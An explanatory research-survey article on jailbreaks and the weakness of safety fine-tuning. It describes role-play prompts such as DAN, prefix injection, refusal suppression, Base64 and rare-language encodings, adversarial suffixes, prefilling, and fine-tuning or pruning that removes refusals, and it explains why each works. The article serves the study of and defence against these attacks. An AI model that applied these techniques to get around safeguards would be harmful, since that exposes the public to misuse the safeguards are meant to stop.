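# Jailbreaks and the robustness of safety fine-tuning

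## What are safety fine-tuning and jailbreaks?

Safety fine-tuning is training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers apply it after the model has learned to write from a very large body of text. Other safeguards include filters (separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs), account monitoring and limits on access. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the iPhone, whose owners began breaking through Apple's restrictions in 2007 to install software of their choice.

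### From predicting text to refusing

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. Because the pick is usually partly random, the model can refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next.

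The probabilities initially come from pretraining, which produces a base model. The training procedure runs the model over existing text and computes a loss at each position, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce the loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

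A base model asked how to hotwire a car continues the question as similar texts in its pretraining data tend to continue. Those texts probably included repair manuals, crime novels and forum threads, so the model may produce instructions, five more questions of the same kind, or a forum reply that tells the asker to call a locksmith. Pretraining did not mark any of these as the right response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper's recipe for training InstructGPT, the forerunner of OpenAI's ChatGPT, became the usual one.

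The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write the replies they would like the model to give, and the model trains on them with the same next-token loss as before. To teach the model to refuse the hotwiring request, a developer supplies a reply that declines and perhaps suggests a locksmith. After enough of these examples, the opening words of a refusal become the most likely continuation of such a request. ChatGPT refused to explain hotwiring when it was released, according to *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022), a blog post in the AI Incident Database.

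Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next. The model generates several replies to one prompt and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give higher scores to the replies that people prefer. Then the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. If the rankers put a polite refusal above a set of hotwiring instructions, the instructions get a low score and become less probable. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the written examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. This is far less data than pretraining uses, but it changed the model's behaviour a great deal. Human raters preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT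 to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

Developers can also replace the human rankers with a language model that ranks replies according to written principles, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that it saves human annotation work. For the hotwiring request, a principle might favour the reply that gives less help with a crime.

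Direct preference optimisation uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps a frozen copy of the starting model. Let *a* be the rise in the log-probability of the preferred reply compared with the frozen copy, and *b* the same quantity for the rejected reply. The loss on the pair is −log σ(β(*a* − *b*)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model keeps to the copy. The loss falls as *a* − *b* grows. When the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected reply gives instructions, training therefore makes the refusal more probable relative to the instructions.

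Whichever method they use, developers also have to include harmless requests in the training data, such as a question about how an ignition switch works. Otherwise they get over-refusal, in which the model turns down anything that resembles a harmful request. Every method uses a finite set of example requests and relies on the model to generalize to new ones. Most jailbreaks exploit requests where the model fails to generalize.

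### What counts as a jailbreak

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. Let *P* be a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation *T* and sends *T*(*P*) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge (a person or a program) finds that the model's reply fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge works from *P* because *T* may have disguised the request beyond recognition. For the hotwiring request, *T* might translate it into a language that is rare in the training data, or split it into several questions that each look innocent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives both techniques as examples, and adds that many leading models now resist most of the methods it lists.

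Xu and colleagues use "jailbreak" only for attacks made through prompts, which excludes retraining the model. In its broader sense, the word also covers attacks on the model's internals, which matter a good deal once the weights are public.

In a jailbreak, the person using the model is the attacker. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which hostile text reaches the model through a document, web page or tool that it processes while working for a user, who is often the victim.

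### What the attacker can reach

The attacks someone can use depend on their access to the system. With chat access alone, an attacker can only send text and read the replies. Black-box attacks, which need no more access than this, include role play, ciphers, persuasion, conversations that escalate over many turns, and asking again. An attacker can automate the work with a second language model that rewrites the request after each refusal. A programming interface usually lets an attacker control a little more of the input than a chat window does. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) also wrote system prompts (standing instructions that a model treats as more trustworthy than a user's messages) and fabricated earlier turns in which the model appeared to have complied already.

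Some developers offer a fine-tuning service, in which the customer uploads example exchanges and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them without releasing the weights. An attacker can upload examples that train the copy to comply with harmful requests, and so undo the refusals by the same method that produced them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that such access may introduce vulnerabilities that are hard to mitigate.

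Attackers can make the search more mechanical by using gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would change the model's output. A program can use them to find an adversarial suffix, a string that makes the model comply when the attacker adds it to a request. The suffix is often gibberish to a human reader, and it works without any change to the model itself. An attacker without access to the target's gradients can run the search on a different model and try the resulting suffix on the target, although it may not work there.

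Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access to its weights, so they can compute its gradients and fine-tune it on any data. They can also edit its activations (the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text) to remove the component that produces refusals. Attacks that use weights, gradients or activations are called white-box attacks. The UK AI Security Institute points out that basic techniques can easily remove refusals, that users can turn off any accompanying filters, and that the developer cannot patch a model it no longer hosts.

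### Counting successes

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it gets a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe a common version in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The tester sends *n* requests and allows up to *K* replies to each. A request counts as a success if a judge rates at least one reply as harmful, and the rate is the number of successes divided by *n*. The rate therefore depends on *K* and the judge as well as the attack.

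More tries raise an attack's success rate even when the attack itself doesn't improve. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 0.01, this chance is 1% for one try and about 60% for 90 tries.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests for each attack on each model. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave this attack 144 successes out of 150, or 96.0%. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the replies were gave it 4 out of 150, or 2.7%. The researchers also read a sample of the replies and found that in 31 of 50 from one model, the model had just translated the request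 back into English. The first judge counted these replies as successes because they contained no refusal phrases, even though they contained no harmful answers.

They also sent 50 undisguised requests to Meta's Llama 2, 100 times each. The phrase-matching judge counted at least one success for every request, and the language-model judge did so for half of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or off-topic, so neither number is an exact count of harmful answers. Still, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request.

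A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain that developers worry about these in particular because a novice attempting a complex process needs help at many steps and cannot check the answers. An attack that works only occasionally is of limited use to a novice, while a universal one in effect removes the safeguards.

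Studies define a universal jailbreak differently. Suppose an attack gets harmful answers to 8 of 10 requests about chemical weapons and 2 of 10 about hacking. Timm and colleagues would count it as universal, because they require success on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. Sharma and colleagues gave their testers ten questions and looked for an attack that got answers to all ten in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, so this attack would not meet their standard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used eight questions and called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five adequate answers, and universal if it got all eight. An attack with an 80% success rate would typically be a high-risk vulnerability but not universal.

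The domain needs stating too. The imaginary attack's success rate across all 20 requests is 50%, which understates its success on chemical weapons and overstates it on hacking. The robustness of real models also varies by domain. When experts at FAR.AI composed attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5, they found no universal jailbreak in biology but many in each of the other four domains they tested.

### From role play to layered safeguards

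OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected several ways users had found past its refusals by the end of that day. The best-known early prompts told the chatbot to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), another AI that did not have to follow OpenAI's rules (Vice, *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*). Sharing such prompts became a hobby, and *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered 1,405 of them from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023. Five reached a success rate of 0.95 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those had been online for more than 240 days. After an OpenAI update in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts had success rates below 0.1. But altering a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their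 success rate from 0.477 back up to 0.857.

Automated attacks appeared in the same year. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) used a model's gradients to search for adversarial suffixes, while PAIR and TAP used one language model to write and refine prompts against another through the chat interface alone. From 2025, some developers added more layers of defense around the model. Anthropic's classifiers, introduced by Sharma and colleagues, screened inputs and outputs, and the 2026 version by Cunningham and colleagues added monitors on the model's activations. Attacks became harder where developers did this. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for misuse in biology and found a universal jailbreak for each. The jailbreak took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known technique for the earlier system, but more than seven hours and a new technique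 for the later one.

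## What does safety fine-tuning change inside a model?

A common view of safety fine-tuning is that it adds a thin layer of refusal and leaves the harmful capability in place. This view combines three claims that need separate evidence. Refusal is shallow if the training mainly changes how a reply begins. It is localised if a small part of the weights produces it and the rest of the model works without that part. It is easily overwritten if a little further training removes it. Refusal could have one of these properties without the others. For example, safety training might affect every token of a reply, yet further training on ten examples might still reverse it.

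### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested for shallowness by comparing safety-tuned models with the base models they came from, one token at a time. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. Then they gave both models the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the *k*th token. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

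D(*k*) = Σ p_tuned(*v*) × log [p_tuned(*v*) / p_base(*v*)]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as their predictions differ more. In the versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with about 7 billion parameters, it was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the tuned model continued it much as the base model would.

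For example, suppose a model can open its reply by complying or by refusing, and if it opens by complying, it can either continue or switch to refusing. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Invented probabilities | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Opens by complying | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Opens by refusing | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| After a compliant opening, goes on | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| After a compliant opening, turns to refusal | 0.05 | 0.10 |

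The divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 1.14 at the opening and 0.02 at the later point. The base model gives a full harmful answer with probability 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%, and the tuned model with probability 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.9%. The tuned model therefore looks safe in ordinary testing, but if something else supplies the compliant opening, it completes the harmful answer 90% of the time.

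Changing the opening of a reply is enough to produce a refusal because base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has started. On the 330 requests, the tuned Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the tuned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues forced the untuned base models to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma. The models had learned this pattern in pretraining, since people who write that they cannot do something seldom go on to do it.

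The usual training methods rarely push a model beyond this shortcut. People who write example refusals begin by refusing, rather than writing half a set of harmful instructions and then stopping. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's replies to harmful requests open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces half-finished harmful answers to be scored, so the training has little effect on how it would continue one.

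The loss function has a similar effect. In next-token training, the size of the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. If the first word of a refusal has probability 0.30, this factor is 0.70. If a word in the middle of the refusal already has probability 0.95, the factor is only 0.05. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this idea to prove that gradients at late positions are small when a model reliably continues what it has begun. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes another cause. Early tokens influence all the predictions that follow, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while late tokens contribute only to their own.

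### When the reply has already begun

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and some commercial interfaces have offered prefilling as a way to steer replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues prefilled the tuned Llama 2 with the start of harmful answers they had collected. The attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with five prefilled tokens and to 57.0% with 40. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, as the shallow account predicts.

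Other attacks reach a compliant opening less directly. Searches for adversarial suffixes usually look for text that makes the reply likely to start with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". Random sampling can also produce an opening that is not a refusal, especially under unusual sampling settings. Varying those settings on the tuned Llama 2 gave a success rate of 54.9% on the 330 requests. The randomness of sampling may partly explain why asking again works.

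*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested more than 20 strategies and found that prefilling was still consistently effective against all the major open-weight models of early 2026. Some large reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, partly resisted generic openings but remained vulnerable to openings tailored to them.

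However, shallowness depends on how developers train the model. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence from Qi, Panda and colleagues applies to the models and attacks they studied. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard direct preference optimisation with a staged version, and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and reported that they diverged strongly from the base model throughout replies to harmful requests, but changed little on general ones.

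Even where the change in output is shallow, the model's activations may still contain information that a reply is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took partly written replies, inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and examined the activations at those tokens. A linear classifier could use these activations to separate harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation improved as the replies got longer. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the reply. So a model can hold information about harm that has little influence on the next word it produces.

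### A small share of the weights

Divergence at the output doesn't show which parts of the model produce a refusal. To find them, Wei, Huang and colleagues removed parts of Llama 2's chat models and measured what was lost (*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, 2024). They scored each weight *w* by |*w* × ∂L/∂*w*|, which estimates how much the loss L would change if *w* were set to zero. They computed one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on answers to ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

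Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. The model's average accuracy on six standard multiple-choice language tests stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 before. Guessing would score about 0.38, so a fall to 0.50 would be a considerable loss. In a second method, which did less damage, the researchers split each weight matrix into simple components, known as ranks, and removed fewer than 100 of the 4,096. In one case the model stopped refusing 71% of plain harmful requests and 97% of those with an adversarial suffix, while its accuracy was still 0.58.

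The judge in these tests only checked for stock refusal phrases, so the results are better evidence that refusals disappeared than that useful harmful answers replaced them.

The subtraction step was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, without sparing those that ordinary answers also needed, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the most important rank for refusal lowered it to 0.38. A model needs much of what it uses for refusing to do everything else too, such as understanding the request and writing a grammatical sentence. The part they could separate from general ability was small and accounted for only some of what produces a refusal.

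In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights. They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with the material to perform it on, because a task such as "design" is harmless when applied to "a cycle" but harmful when applied to "a bomb". They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to carry out the tasks, and then fine-tuned it to output a "null" token, representing a refusal, whenever the combination was unsafe. They used three fine-tuning methods, including supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and repeated some of the analysis on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

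After safety fine-tuning, safe and unsafe inputs produced separate clusters of activations, particularly in the deeper layers. A single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the spread of the unsafe cluster (by the sum of its singular values), compared with 12% for the safe cluster. In the layers examined, the change in weights from safety fine-tuning, ΔW, had a substantial effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. Its output also pointed mostly in directions that the original weights did not use. Scaling ΔW up made the model refuse more firmly while maintaining its performance on safe inputs.

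On this account, safety fine-tuning adds a small operation that diverts inputs the network has classed as unsafe, and leaves the machinery for carrying out tasks unchanged. A jailbreak then only has to avoid the diversion. Against a model trained by direct preference optimisation, the strongest artificial prompt jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time and the weakest 31.5%. The successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW barely affected them. The toy language is much simpler than English, but Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in the Llama models. Work on the refusal direction, a single direction in a model's activations whose removal stops it refusing, also supports this account.

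Later evidence limits the claim of localisation. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) examined five Llama and Qwen models and found no region of weight space that belongs to safety alone. The directions in which safety training moved the weights amplified both useful and harmful behaviour. This doesn't contradict the pruning results, because removing a small set of weights can break refusal even if those weights also serve other functions.

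Refusal also weakens when a model is altered for reasons unrelated to safety. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) examined small language models after developers had removed whole layers to save computation. The share of unsafe prompts refused fell in every model family tested, from a range of 66–97% to a range of 29–51%. If untargeted damage has this effect, an attacker may not need to know which weights safety depends on.

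### What a little further training does

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how further training affects a model's safety. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, and Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model directly. Some training sets paired harmful requests with harmful answers, while others were Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and replies. GPT-4 then scored the fine-tuned models' replies to 330 harmful requests, none of which were in the harmful training sets. The table gives the share of replies that received the highest harm score. The rates before fine-tuning differ partly because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

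| Model | Further training on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than $0.20, is good evidence that safety fine-tuning had not removed the model's harmful capability. The test requests covered 11 kinds of misuse, from malware to fraud, and ten examples could not have taught the model how to answer them all, so it must already have had most of the knowledge.

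Shallowness helps explain why so little training is enough to undo safety training. In the invented example above, the tuned model gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.01, so the loss on that opening is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The loss on continuing is −ln 0.90, or about 0.1. Training on harmful answers therefore has its strongest effect on the opening, where most of the safety training took effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples. The gradients and the change in predictions were largest at the first tokens, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six weight updates.

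They tested the explanation by repeating the attack with a penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens close to the original model's predictions. The attack then succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could impose such a penalty on its customers, but nobody can impose it on people who have downloaded the weights.

The location of refusal in the weights explains much less. Wei and colleagues froze the weights that mattered most for refusal in Llama 2 Chat, then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca examples. Fine-tuning on 50 examples raised the attack success rate to 0.91, whether nearly half of the weights were frozen or none were. Freezing helped noticeably only when the training set had ten examples. Further training can evidently bypass the weights that carry refusal without changing them, so protecting a small set of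 safety weights would not protect the refusals.

### Closed models and harmless data

Companies that sell fine-tuning screen the data their customers upload, but in early 2025 this did not prevent the loss of refusal. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, every model scored above 80% and refused very little. These models are now old, and the researchers noted that a simple output filter would have stopped their attacks. But the refusal trained into the closed models themselves held up no better than that of an open-weight DeepSeek model in the same test.

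*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that the most effective jailbreak prompts also tended to do the most damage when included in fine-tuning data. Prompt attacks and training attacks may therefore exploit some of the same weaknesses.

It is less obvious why harmless data should weaken refusal. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the damage depends on how closely the new data resembles the original safety data. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers trained the base version of Llama 2 to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They trained some versions on safety examples whose internal representations were similar to those of the later fine-tuning data, and others on examples whose representations were dissimilar.

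With 5,000 safety examples, the two versions started out almost equally safe, giving harmful answers to 7.00% and 6.67% of test requests. After training on Alpaca, the rate rose to 44.67% for the version with similar safety data and 39.67% for the version with dissimilar data. The largest reported gap, 10.33 percentage points, came from a variant in which the researchers also mixed safety examples into the later training. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the version with dissimilar data did slightly worse, at 69.67% against 67.00%. Using dissimilar safety data seems to reduce accidental damage modestly but offer little protection against a deliberate attack.

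The form of the harmless data mattered more. Hsiung and colleagues picked 100 Alpaca examples that asked for lists, and training on them raised both versions' rate of harmful responses above 70%. They suggest that models overfit to such uniform data. A company that screens uploads for harmful content would have no obvious reason to reject these examples.

The damage from harmless data also varies from model to model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, that purely harmless examples can compromise refusal. They found that how well fine-tuning attacks worked in general depended strongly on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size.

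### TamperBench

Results like these are hard to compare because each study chooses its own models, data and judge. A defence can also look strong because its designers put little effort into attacking it. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. Most of the attacks fine-tuned the model, on either harmful or harmless data, and one altered its internal representations. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to withstand attack.

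For each pair of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. They needed this limit because careless tampering can badly damage a model's abilities. Without it, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%, and a model in that state gives little real help with anything, even when it doesn't refuse.

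The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. Some were base models that had rarely refused to begin with, and one Mistral model scored 0.64 before any tampering. But the result also held for the Llama chat models, which had substantial safety training. In smaller trials on larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, so larger models were no safer in this range.

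The specially hardened models did little better. TAR, which simulates tampering during training, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Tuning two defences helped against a much weaker attack that used fewer training steps and only 2% harmful data. Against that attack, one defence cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, both tuned defences still left scores of at least 0.82.

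The effects of safety training may survive tampering better in some models than in others. After tampering, Llama chat models refused about as often as Llama base models. The chat versions of Qwen3 remained somewhat less harmful than their base versions, partly because they still refused more often and partly because their harmful answers were of lower quality. Under malicious attacks, the 4-billion-parameter chat model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base model.

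### Erased or hidden?

A model that stops refusing after further training may still contain whatever produced its refusals. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that this is true of reasoning models. They studied two small models, based on Llama and Qwen, that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The models gave harmful answers 33% and 45% of the time on one set of harmful requests, and both did so 29% of the time on another.

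Adding safety-related text to the prompt lowered these rates. The most effective version cut the rate on the second set to 1% for both models, but their accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 11 percentage points. Li, Si and colleagues then adapted the pruning method of Wei and colleagues to remove weights that were important for reasoning but not for refusing. This made both models clearly safer, whereas removing a random 20% of the weights made no difference. The researchers conclude that reasoning training had masked the safety mechanism without removing it. They report similar results for a medical model.

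The pruning experiment is stronger evidence than the prompts. Even an untuned base model refuses once its reply starts with an apology, so the refusals that a prompt brings back might come from pretraining alone. According to the paper, this series of reasoning models did not start from safety-tuned ones, so it is also unclear how much of the recovered refusal is left over from earlier safety training. The experiments do show that a model can answer harmful requests and still have a working route to refusal that ordinary prompts fail to activate.

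Developers can also restore lost refusals by retraining a model or editing its weights. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* retrained a pruned Qwen model on a mixture that included safety examples, and the model regained the original's refusals, including its refusal of 51% of harmless prompts. After retraining on a mixture without safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights, which requires no training. These repairs suit developers who have weakened a model by accident, but an attacker who removed the refusals on purpose has no reason to apply them.

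## Why do plain-language prompts still get through?

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes, which they named competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, to explain why wording alone can get past a model's refusals. Both come from how developers train models. Most later work starts from these two causes, although *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a hypothesis and says that researchers do not understand well enough why safeguards fail.

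### Two causes

Developers train one model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. In prefix injection, the user tells the model to open its reply with a particular cheerful phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. Its pretrained tendency to continue what it has begun then makes it more likely to answer the request, as in prefilling. In refusal suppression, the user exploits the same conflict by forbidding apologies, disclaimers and words common in refusals.

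Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn Base64 from their pretraining data and can follow instructions written in it. The safety examples probably contain no Base64, so the model has never learned to refuse a request written that way, and it decodes the request and answers it.

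Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested 30 prompts, built mostly on these two ideas, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all leading models in early 2023. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, so the developers had already trained against requests like these. They labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer to the original request as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

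| Technique | Cause | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | None | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting | Control | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | Control | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and reply | Mismatched generalisation | 34% | 38% |
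| Popular role-play prompt (AIM) | Competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together | Both | 56% | 66% |
| The same three with added demands on style, content and format | Both | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 techniques | Either | 100% | 100% |

The two controls are good evidence for competing objectives. Each keeps the form of the attack and removes only the part that should cause the conflict, and most or all of the effect disappears.

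Combining techniques also succeeded on more requests than the separate techniques did in total. On Claude, prefix injection succeeded on 0 of the 32 requests, refusal suppression on 5 and Base64 on 12, so at most 17 requests could be jailbroken with one of them alone. The combination succeeded on 21. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that the second cause explains this, because combining techniques that a model resists individually may produce a prompt further outside the model's safety training.

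The strongest combination did about as well on 317 new requests that GPT-4 had written. It succeeded on 93% of them against GPT-4 and 87% against Claude. However, the evidence for both causes is indirect because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety data.

### What the two causes predict about larger models

If competing objectives are the problem, making the model larger will not solve it, because the conflict is in what the developer trains the model to do. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning step, for example, rewarded highly scored replies, but it also penalised the model for drifting from its starting point and rewarded it for still predicting ordinary text well. Even safety training therefore involved a trade-off between safety and the other two terms.

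Mismatched generalisation could get worse with size, since a larger model can handle more kinds of input and the safety data may not cover them. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests. In 91% of cases its reply was unclear, mostly because it could not follow the encoding. GPT-4 could follow it, which made it vulnerable. But GPT-4 was less vulnerable to the AIM role play, which succeeded on 75% of requests, compared with 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

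Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as capable as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64, for instance, cannot flag a request written in it.

Their prediction concerns only scaling, and developers have since changed safety training as well. Many leading models now resist most published techniques, so refusals don't have to weaken as models become more capable. But new abilities can bring new weaknesses. Fortune (2025) reported on an attack called Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which hides a harmful command in a reasoning model's chain of thought. It succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests on major commercial models, although researchers had expected longer reasoning to strengthen refusal.

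### Sorting the prompt attacks

Role play mostly exploits competing objectives. Prompts such as DAN give the model a dense set of instructions for playing a character, and many also make it start its reply with the character's name, which works like prefix injection. Training against role play can stop these attacks without helping against others. Anthropic appears to have done this for Claude v1.3, which resisted every role-play prompt in the *Jailbroken* test but was vulnerable to Base64 attacks. It also refused a harmless request made inside a role play.

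Jailbreaks that rely on false authority are usually classed as exploiting a conflict between the model's objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* argues that claiming an educational or research purpose strengthens the pull towards helpfulness. But a false claim can also work by making a harmful request look legitimate, in which case those objectives need not conflict.

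Encodings such as Morse code, rare languages, sensitive words split into pieces and unusual output formats all exploit mismatched generalisation. These attacks work only on a model that understands the disguise. GPT-4's replies to requests in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, were unclear 62% of the time. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the small models that translated Zulu requests back into English had the same limitation.

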